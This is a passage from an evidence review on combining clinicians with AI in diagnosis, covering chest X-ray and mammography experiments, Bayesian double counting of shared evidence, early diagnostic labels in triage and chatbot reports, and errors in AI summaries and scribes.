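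Much of the case for role separation rests on an experiment that Rajpurkar ran with three economists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gave the probability of each abnormality from the image alone.

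Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologist used a slider to rate its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, a cloudy area in the lung and an abnormality of the heart or the center of the chest.

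The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness that another avoids. In the largest, 159 radiologists read X-rays from different patients in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

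Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to judge every case. They counted a finding as present if the probabilities the radiologists gave averaged above 50%. This standard would penalize a participant who was right when all five experts were wrong. The main results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

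On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88. The radiologists did pay attention to the AI, since seeing its prediction narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But on average the prediction did not make them significantly more accurate, and it slowed them by about 4%. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

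The average includes both gains and losses. The AI's prediction helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure on her own. It did harm when it was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there. A radiologist who used the prediction perfectly would do no worse on average with it than without it, because she could always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have combined the prediction with their own judgment incorrectly.

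### Counting the same X-ray twice

A doctor can mistakenly treat an AI's reading of an image as new evidence when it is mostly the same evidence again. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. By Bayes' rule, one flag raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 6.5%. If the two work from different evidence, such as a bedside examination and laboratory tests, a second flag raises it to 83.1%.

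Now suppose the doctor and the AI react to the same faint shadow on the same X-ray. Among patients the doctor has flagged, the AI flags 95% of those with the disease and 80% of those without it. (These two figures are invented.) The AI's flag now has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, and raises the probability of disease from 6.5% to only 7.7%. A doctor who treats the flag as independent multiplies the odds by 70 again and believes the probability is 83%. She may start treatment, even though about 92 of every 100 such patients do not have the disease.

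Disagreement would have been more informative. If the AI had not flagged the X-ray, the likelihood ratio would have been 5/20, or one quarter, and the probability would have fallen to 1.7%. This favors recording the clinician's diagnosis first, because a doctor who has already adopted the AI's answer no longer has a separate judgment that could differ from it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested for this mistake with a model of how a radiologist updates her opinion. In terms of odds, it is roughly:

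odds after seeing the AI = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (odds from her own reading)^d

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she gives it too much, which they call automation bias. The correct likelihood ratio for the AI's prediction accounts for what she has already seen in the image. If she uses the ratio the prediction would have on its own, she double counts information, which they call signal dependence neglect.

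The best-fitting version of the model had b = 0.26, d = 0.87 and double counting. With this b, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. So the radiologists in this experiment relied too little on the AI, the opposite of what one would expect from most warnings about automation bias.

Underweighting the AI makes the errors from double counting smaller, but it cannot correct a step in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 20% of X-rays, a radiologist puts its probability at 70% from her own reading, and the AI then puts it at 40%. Taken alone, the AI's 40% would support the finding, because it is well above the usual 20%. But if the AI had detected what she saw, it would normally have given a higher number, so 40% should have made her less sure. With the estimated values of b and d, and leaving out the model's constant term, she would instead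 go from 70% to about 73%.

The researchers sorted the readings by how double counting would affect each one. Error here is the distance, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict.

| Effect of double counting | Share of readings | Change in error with AI | Change if she had followed Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, step too small or correct | 24.7% | 11.1 lower | 23.8 lower |
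| Right direction, step too large | 53.8% | 3.3 higher | 0.9 lower |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | 4.3 higher | 8.3 lower |

The gains and losses in the third column almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares, which explains how an AI better than most radiologists could fail to improve their performance on average.

The result suggests that recording a diagnosis first is not enough. The estimates come from the two designs in which radiologists also judged each case without AI, and in one of them they always did so beforehand, yet they still combined their own opinions with the AI's badly. A recorded diagnosis preserves the clinician's view, but she also needs to know how much the AI's view adds to it.

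### Which cases to give to whom

Given how radiologists actually behave, Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the dollar cost assigned to a miss. From the radiologists' decisions, they estimated that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

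For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to about half, and read most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. This is because the prediction helps radiologists most when the AI is confident, and in those cases the AI did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better without its prediction. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, the best policy would send far more cases to a radiologist and AI together.

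It is uncertain how far this applies to the rest of medicine. The radiologists read old cases and considered one finding at a time. The AI, an academic system from 2019, gave them only a probability, without an explanation. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI. A chatbot that can ask about a knee operation does something quite different from scoring an image.

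A second experiment supports part of the result. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked online participants to check whether statements were true. The best policy again let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the rest to people. Showing those people the AI's assessment added almost nothing. But if a person had to make every decision, as the law often requires in medicine, seeing the assessment made them significantly more accurate. Participants gave the AI's assessment about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment, whereas the radiology study attributed the problem to people giving the AI too little weight. A hospital that trained its doctors to trust AI more might therefore be addressing the wrong problem.

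The same study estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, in place of GPT-4o, the best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Some writers on medicine have begun to draw a similar conclusion. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy.

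Amin and colleagues explain in theory why the answer should differ between tasks. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has, and assume that the person counts the shared information twice. When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. When it is high, it is best to use only the person or only the AI, whichever is better. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray have a great deal of overlap, while a physician who has just found a swollen calf has very little with an AI that has read 20 years of records, so exchanging information is most useful for the second pair.

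### What would decide between them

Researchers could measure how often clinicians and an AI miss the same cases by having them judge the same patients separately, waiting for a confirmed diagnosis, and counting how often both were wrong. If each misses 10% of cases for unrelated reasons, both will miss about 1%, and comparing their opinions could expose most of the errors. If both work from the same faulty summary, they may miss nearly the same 10%. Comparing their opinions would then expose very few errors, and someone would have to go back to the patient to find the rest.

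A trial comparing an early list with a recorded diagnosis would have to let clinicians decide what to ask and which tests to order, because the argument for the early list is about those choices. Researchers cannot test that argument with a written case that supplies every finding. The trial would also need cases in which the list leaves out the right diagnosis, to find out how often clinicians think of it anyway.

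The value of role separation depends mainly on how often the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose it clears 600 of 1,000 chest X-rays as normal, and three of those patients have something serious. At the 2.8 minutes that radiologists in the experiment took per patient, reading the 600 would take 28 hours, and at $10 each it would cost $6,000. If the radiologist finds all three patients, the cost is $2,000 for each one found. If she expects normal images and finds only one, the cost is $6,000 for that patient, and the second reading doesn't help the other two. A hospital could estimate both the AI's misses and the radiologist's by having her read a random sample of the cleared images, mixed in with others, without seeing the AI's result.

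Training could also change the comparison. The advice to keep radiologists and AI apart depends on radiologists continuing to combine the AI's opinion with their own as badly as they did in this experiment. They saw 50 example cases with the AI's output before starting, but the experiment did not test the effect of longer practice with the AI.

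## Does an early label narrow what is looked for later?

The proposals for an earlier check all assume that a diagnosis suggested at the start changes what clinicians look for afterwards. A reviewer who has all the facts can correct a wrong first guess, but some of those facts will be missing if the suggestion also changed which questions clinicians asked and which tests they ordered.

### A misleading finding at the start or at the end

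Researchers usually infer premature closure from its results, such as an incomplete list of problems. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it as it happened by timing how long participants spent reading. The 58 participants were fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Every case had three versions: one with a misleading finding near the beginning, one with it at the end, and one without it. Each student saw four cases in each version.

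In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in his upper abdomen, a liver that feels irregular, spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, and abnormal liver tests. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis. He also had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and a student who answers "recurrent prostate cancer" has been misled by that history.

The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens. The software recorded how long each student spent on each screen, and the researchers divided that time by the number of words.

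| Misleading finding | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Diagnoses that followed the misleading finding | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.463 |

The finding misled students wherever it appeared in the case. They were least accurate when it came early, but the difference between early and late was not statistically significant. They read significantly faster than usual only when it came early. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that these students accepted a wrong idea and then put less effort into the rest of the case, but concede that the students might instead have read on mainly to confirm what they already believed.

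The instructions may have enlarged the effect. Students had to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible without compromising accuracy, and they read that "the first impression is often correct". Reading time with a late finding fell exactly halfway between the other two, so the experiment doesn't establish that an early finding speeds up reading more than a late one. Reading time is also a cruder measure of attention than the eye-tracking that researchers use with radiologists.

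These students knew too little to diagnose most of the cases even without a distraction. Al Essa and colleagues think this matters a great deal. In their earlier experiments, physicians who knew which findings distinguish a disease from similar ones were not misled in this way.

### Would a rational reader do the same?

Geoff Norman, who studies clinical reasoning at McMaster University, doubts that a bias is needed to explain the experiment's results. In *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) points out that only the people who designed the case know the finding is misleading. To the student, it is one more fact about the patient, which a rational reader should take into account.

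Bayes' rule illustrates his point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everything else about the lawyer makes cirrhosis eight times as likely as a return of his cancer, and that his history of cancer should divide that ratio by four. The ratio ends up at 2 to 1 whether the reader considers the history of cancer first or last. Now suppose a student doesn't recognize the signs of liver disease, so she puts the ratio at only 2 to 1 before considering that history. Dividing by four then gives her 1 to 2, and she picks the cancer even though she has reasoned correctly from what she knows.

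This explains most of the results, including why the finding lowered accuracy, why wrong answers followed it, and why its position made no significant difference to accuracy. Norman says he confirmed the argument by having an AI system work through the cirrhosis case as a Bayesian calculation.

The faster reading is harder to explain this way. A reader who means to use all the evidence has no reason to hurry through the examination because of something in the history. She might hurry if she thought the answer was nearly settled and her time was short, as she had been told in the instructions. That could be sensible only if she had good grounds for being so sure. Most students who saw the finding early did not have such grounds, since they were right about one time in nine.

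Norman argues more broadly that researchers have spent five decades adding to the list of biases, often without good evidence, and that teaching doctors to recognize them has done little to reduce errors. In an earlier review, Norman (2016) accepted that experimenters can induce biases but found it "not well established" how far they cause real diagnostic errors.

Part of the difficulty is that experts can't agree on when a bias is present. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, including Norman, gave 37 physicians eight cases and asked which biases from a list they saw. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They agreed on whether a particular bias was present barely more often than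 chance. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew more about the subject than most doctors.

This weakens studies that count biases after an error is discovered, such as the one by Graber and colleagues. It does not affect evidence about what clinicians do when given a diagnosis, because researchers can count diagnoses, questions and tests without judging whether anyone was biased.

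In a Dutch experiment, *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), medical interns read six letters referring patients to an emergency department. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two gave only the main complaint. The interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. But the suggestions had no significant effect on their accuracy, confidence or speed.

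So a label can shorten the list of possible diagnoses without making the answer worse, and it can add one that the reader would have missed. In a case of ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary), 2 of 12 interns made the diagnosis without a suggestion and 6 of 12 made it with the correct one, although these numbers are too small to prove anything. The interns also had all the facts in front of them, and a shorter list does more harm when the reader has to decide what to find out next. In an earlier experiment that Staal and colleagues cite, physicians who began with a diagnosis, right or wrong, asked fewer questions about the patient's history.

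### "Heart failure" in the triage note

Ly and colleagues studied almost exactly the bus driver's situation in real patients, using records of 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath. Before a physician saw them, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, based on what the patient reported. The nurse mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, and in the rest recorded shortness of breath without mentioning heart failure.

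The comparison below adjusts for differences between patients, including recent surgery, cancer, earlier clots and the number of recent hospital stays for heart failure. It also compares visits to the same physician, to account for some doctors being more cautious than others.

| Outcome | Nurse's entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Any test for a clot in the emergency department | 8.8% | 13.4% |
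| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| BNP test, for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot in the lung diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot in the lung diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the entry mentioned heart failure, physicians tested for clots about a third less often, and 15.5 minutes later when they did. They also ordered more tests for heart failure.

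Norman's objection probably does not apply here, because the nurse's words seem to have added little information. A rational doctor should test less if patients with "heart failure" in the entry are less likely to have a clot. But the 30-day clot rates did not differ significantly, so the words seem to have had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for a clot. The physicians also learned little about heart failure from them, because every one of these patients already had that diagnosis in the record.

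But the nurses did not add the words at random. These patients tended to have had heart failure for longer, and the records left out some signs that might have affected a physician's decision, such as swelling in both legs. A patient who tells the nurse that his heart is the problem will probably tell the doctor too, so the doctor may have followed the patient's account rather than the nurse's entry, as could have happened with the bus driver's wife.

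Later care did find the clots. When the entry mentioned heart failure, emergency physicians diagnosed about 8 clots per 10,000 visits, and the total had reached about 120 by day 30. Without the mention, the figures were 23 and 110. Emergency departments therefore left most clots undiagnosed whatever the nurse wrote, and Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of the delay.

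The equal rates at 30 days offer some support for late review, because they show that doctors can still make a diagnosis after an early label has delayed it. But they don't show whether this happened because a senior physician read the chart, a doctor examined the patient again, or the patient came back sicker. The estimate is also imprecise, compatible with a range from 23 fewer clots to 36 more per 10,000 visits. It leaves out clots that nobody diagnosed, and it assumes that those found within 30 days were already there at the visit. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delay harmed anyone.

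In this study, a person wrote the label. A physician might give the same label less weight if it came from a program, or more if she believed the program had read the whole record.

### A chatbot's report before the appointment

The closest test of an AI label in real care is a randomized trial by Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. It involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to PreA, a chatbot built on an OpenAI language model, either alone or with a staff member's help. PreA then sent the specialist a report with the patient's history, suggested tests, and one to three possible diagnoses. For the other patients, the specialist received only age and sex.

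Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes without it. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

A shorter consultation after a suggested diagnosis could be a sign of premature closure or of an efficient doctor working from a good history. To distinguish between these, Tao and colleagues compared the specialists' notes. A program used to sort the notes by whether the patient had used PreA did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment. They take this as strong evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote.

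This result counts against the worry about early labels, and it comes from ordinary patient appointments. But a comparison of averages would probably miss a few patients misled by a wrong suggestion. The trial did not deliberately introduce errors or follow patients to a confirmed diagnosis. The diagnoses in PreA's reports and the specialists' notes agreed in 66.7% of cases and rarely conflicted, but in most of the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing to compare.

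PreA also gave evidence for and against each diagnosis, which the bus driver's triage line did not. Specialists who see the evidence against a diagnosis may be less likely to stop looking for others.

### How a label loses its source and its doubt

The triage software's entry for the bus driver, "known heart failure", was true but omitted that his wife had attributed that night's symptoms to his heart. Nobody noted that heart failure was only the probable cause, or that no one had considered a clot.

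People also lose information in this way when no AI is involved. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review of handovers to hospital wards, describes the move as a transfer of diagnostic reasoning and unfinished tests along with the patient, and cites studies in which uncertainty was poorly managed during the transfer. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, physicians' handovers contained on average only 51.9% of the information that experts considered essential. The receiving physicians asked questions, but only one of them, in one case, summarized the handover back to check their understanding. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* cites reports that 30% to 45% of emergency handovers omit essential information.

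An AI summary may well be better than a physician's. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the single sentence that usually opens an emergency physician's note. Emergency physicians compared the AI's sentence with the treating physician's for 99 visits, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI's sentence higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness and usefulness.

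The comparison somewhat favored the AI, because the raters checked both sentences against the notes the model had received. Anything the treating physician had learned at the bedside could look unsupported. The raters also couldn't notice when a sentence left out a fact that wasn't in those notes.

The model chose which notes to read based on the complaint the triage nurse had entered, and it used about half of those available. For eight patients with shortness of breath, it always read the heart tracing and the imaging reports, and never the notes from consulting specialists. The first description of the problem therefore determined which parts of the record reached the next reader, although selecting notes this way is a reasonable way to save time and resembles what a busy physician does. The choice was also limited to notes from the patient's last admission to the same hospital, which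 would not have included a letter like the one from the bus driver's surgeon.

In one case, both the AI and the physician wrote that the patient had had a clot in a vein that drains the brain. Doctors had suspected one, but the final MRI did not appear to show it. Physicians can turn a suspicion into a stated fact without AI, and AI does not necessarily correct it.

The first version of the summarizer also sometimes attributed old test results to the current visit. In the bus driver's case, last spring's high BNP could have appeared as a second reason to diagnose heart failure tonight. Golchini and colleagues reduced these errors by showing the model example summaries, but did not eliminate them.

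In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a statement. They collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 statements such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of pneumonia", and had three models released in 2025 summarise the documents for handover. The summaries mentioned about half of the conditions. Of these, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty and 38% to 42% became definite statements. Multiplying the share mentioned by the share preserved gives about 24 of every 100 original statements that reached the summary with their certainty unchanged.

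Some of that loss is harmless, since summaries have to leave things out. Instructing the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised the share preserved to 56–63%. When asked directly, one model classified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time, which suggests that models often leave out doubt they can detect.

These percentages are rough. About a third of the statements were denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", rather than tentative diagnoses. A rule-based program labeled the documents, and reviewers found 82% of a sample of its labels correct. Du and colleagues did not test whether the changes affected clinicians' decisions.

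Uncertainty was preserved much better in an experiment by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. One model added a diagnosis to hospital records that did not mention it, wording it as a possibility. A second model then summarized the hospital stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. Almost all the summaries that included it still described it as possible, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed.

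The two studies used different models and judged certainty differently. Du and colleagues searched the text for particular words. Liu and colleagues had another model read the summaries, and a physician who checked 24 pairs of summaries agreed with that model on 22. Liu and colleagues also followed one inserted diagnosis at a time, often with a long passage of text around it. The evidence that AI summaries drop diagnoses is therefore stronger than the evidence on how often they make a doubtful diagnosis sound certain.

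An unsupported diagnosis usually adds to the next doctor's list of possible diagnoses, so its first effect may be an unnecessary test rather than premature closure. The physician judged 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt needless tests or a change in care. The next doctor cannot tell that no clinician ever suspected the disease, and standard summary-quality scores did not reveal the problem either.

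AI summaries in a patient's record can also make later summaries less accurate. When they made up half of the record, the next summary was rated 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the record contained the same amount of copied human text. Copied notes that a model had merely reworded had no such effect, so the drop came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest. They inserted the AI text into old records, and nobody has yet shown how the effect builds up in a working hospital.

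Linking each statement to its source would restore some of the information a label leaves out. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot in which physicians using such links often reviewed charts faster without becoming less accurate. The summaries were for patients with heart failure, and the model filled in a fixed list of facts relevant to that disease. This works well when heart failure is the problem, but the same summary for the bus driver would be about the wrong disease, even if every fact in it were correct and linked to its source.

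### Notes that AI scribes write

An AI scribe, like the program that drafted the bus driver's admission note, listens to a consultation and writes it up. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. An AI model searched for possible errors and set aside those it rated least important. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each of the rest. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. A scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided many of those inventions.

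Some of the errors could close a diagnosis by adding evidence to the notes that nobody had collected. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if they had included a physical examination. Scribes recorded planned tests as already done, including a heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange with reception. They also recorded patients as denying symptoms that nobody had asked about. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found them red and swollen, but the scribe recorded the patient as denying both.

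Such an error could keep a patient from getting a scan he needs. Suppose the bus driver's physician had found both the knee replacement and the swollen calf and told him she would arrange a CT scan, but the scribe wrote that he had already had it. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, his probability of a clot is 14%. The night doctor sees no mention of a clot and assumes the scan was normal. A normal scan would divide the odds by about ten, lowering the probability to 1.7%. That is below the 2% at which a scan is worth doing, so the night doctor has no reason to order one.

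One scribe made the opposite error. It often left out the working diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, so the note contained a plan with no explanation. The next doctor is not influenced by the label, but also cannot see the reasoning behind the treatment.

Estimates of how common these errors are depend heavily on how strictly reviewers judge them. Fox and colleagues had the same model review a sample of the possible errors twice, and it accepted 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians who checked samples confirmed 32 of 33 errors that the models had accepted, but they also confirmed all 13 that the models had rejected, so the strict count probably misses many real errors.

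Other comparisons also show omissions. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products omitted something at least once. The American College of Physicians' *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports an evaluation in which AI notes were consistently worse than human clinicians' notes, especially in thoroughness. None of these comparisons measures how many errors a doctor would correct before signing.

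### Tests that nobody ordered

A reviewer can catch a false statement in a note more easily than a missing test, because a test that nobody ordered usually isn't mentioned in the record. The laboratory page lists only the results that came back, so it doesn't show that a different first impression would have prompted a scan.

The figures from Ly and colleagues imply that out of 1,000 patients whose triage entry mentions heart failure, emergency physicians test about 88 for a clot. About 12 of the 1,000 turn out to have one, and emergency physicians find, on average, fewer than one of those 12. A reviewer the next morning has to pick out the other 11, whose charts may look much like those of hundreds of untested patients without a clot.

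The reviewer may even find those charts reassuring. Physicians ordered more BNP tests because of the label, and a high result will seem to confirm it, as the bus driver's did. The chart therefore contains more findings that agree with the label and fewer that could have contradicted it, so a reviewer can weigh each finding correctly and still agree with the diagnosis even if it is wrong.

She can do better by asking what should be in the chart but isn't. For that she needs a list from outside the chart, such as the usual causes of sudden breathlessness and the finding that would rule out each one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study of scribes by Fox and colleagues, found that AI models checking clinical notes were also poor at noticing what was missing, but improved when they had to look for specific facts one at a time. Those facts came from the consultation,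 though, so a checker working from the transcript could not have learned about the bus driver's knee, which nobody mentioned.

None of these studies followed an AI's wrong label from the first note, through the tests that doctors did or did not order, to a confirmed diagnosis, so direct evidence for the whole sequence is missing. Ly and colleagues followed a label to tests and diagnoses, but a nurse had written it. Tao and colleagues studied labels from an AI, but not whether the final diagnoses were right. The studies of summaries and scribes examined only the text, before anyone used it to treat a patient.

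A hospital with triage software could run much of that study by randomly choosing whether the software's summary names an old diagnosis or gives only the symptoms. Ly and colleagues suggest that nurses' entries should also give only the symptoms. If the software's label reduced testing for clots as much as the nurses' words seemed to, a study with about 730 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. To detect the corresponding difference in clots diagnosed in the emergency department, the hospital would need about 11,000 patients in each group.

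## Do reviewers catch the AI errors put before them?

Hospitals rarely know how many AI errors their reviewers miss, because an error that nobody notices leaves no record. Researchers can count misses only in cases whose answers they already know. They either plant wrong advice in some of those cases or pick cases that a real AI got wrong, and then measure how often reviewers accept the wrong advice.

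### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, from several institutions in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendation for each. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

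Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap that came to 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second group did so in 76.1%.

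These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because both groups had sound advice in three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap came from the other three, and the physicians given planted errors would have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases. They would have caught most of the errors, but missed far more diagnoses than with good advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

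The trial had no group working without AI, so its 14-point difference combines the help physicians lost when the advice was wrong with any harm the wrong advice did. If these physicians would have scored 73% on their own, the flawed recommendations did not lower their scores compared with having no AI. Everyone had also taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training protected them. It does show that even after 20 hours of training, physicians scored lower when given the flawed recommendations.

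### A missing mark and a false one

A physician can dispute a wrong recommendation, but an AI that examines images can also be wrong by marking nothing, which leaves the physician with no claim to dispute.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error. Ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's commercial AI, which marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers knew from pathology results or three years of follow-up which women had cancer. The AI made the errors itself, but the researchers had chosen the cases to include many of them.

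| Cases | What the readers had to do | Median success without AI | Median success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Detect the cancer (sensitivity) | 71% | 39% |
| 14 false alarms | Clear the woman (specificity) | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 10 without the AI but only five or six with it. The AI also raised false alarms for 14 women. The typical reader cleared three of them without the AI and five or six with it.

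Oddly, false alarms from the AI made readers better at recognizing a healthy breast. One of the images, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, may show why. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on this image without AI, but only two did so with it. A reader already worried about a shadow may find such a low score reassuring.

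Everyone read without AI first, so readers might also have become less willing to recall women in the second round for some other reason. Recalling fewer women overall would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, which is the pattern in the table. The eye-tracking results are somewhat at odds with this explanation. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, so they had not simply started to read every image differently.

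Readers' eyes settled on the image 0.44 times a second when the AI had missed a cancer, down from 0.47 without AI. When the AI had raised a false alarm, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so missed lesions.

The change in eye movements is small compared with the drop in cancers found. Readers took about 25 seconds over an image with no marks, so a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 pauses per second lowers the number of pauses per image by less than one. Some readers may never have looked at the cancer. Others may have looked at it and decided that the AI would have marked it if it mattered.

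### Why a missing mark is harder to question

A reader can reject a false mark in a few seconds by comparing the marked spot with what she knows of cysts and scars. To find an abnormality the AI failed to mark, she has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI.

Marks also draw attention away from the rest of the image. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study led by Jessie Gommers at Radboud University Medical Center. Radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers presents this as an advantage, which is true when the cancer lies in a flagged area.

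Readers also learn from ordinary work to distrust marks and trust unmarked images. In an invented example, 6 of 1,000 women screened have cancer, and an AI marks the images of five of them and of 95 healthy women. Of the 100 marked images, 95 are false alarms, so a reader gets constant practice at rejecting marks. Only one of the 900 unmarked images contains a cancer. A reader could work for weeks without seeing such a case, and if she misses one, she may never find out.

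She is also right to find the missing mark somewhat reassuring. Suppose she thinks a faint shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, she recalls women when the chance is above 5%, and a missing mark is less than a fifth as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it. Bayes' rule then lowers the 10% to about 2%, so she doesn't recall the woman. But if the AI tends to miss the same faint cancers that she finds hard to see, she is counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

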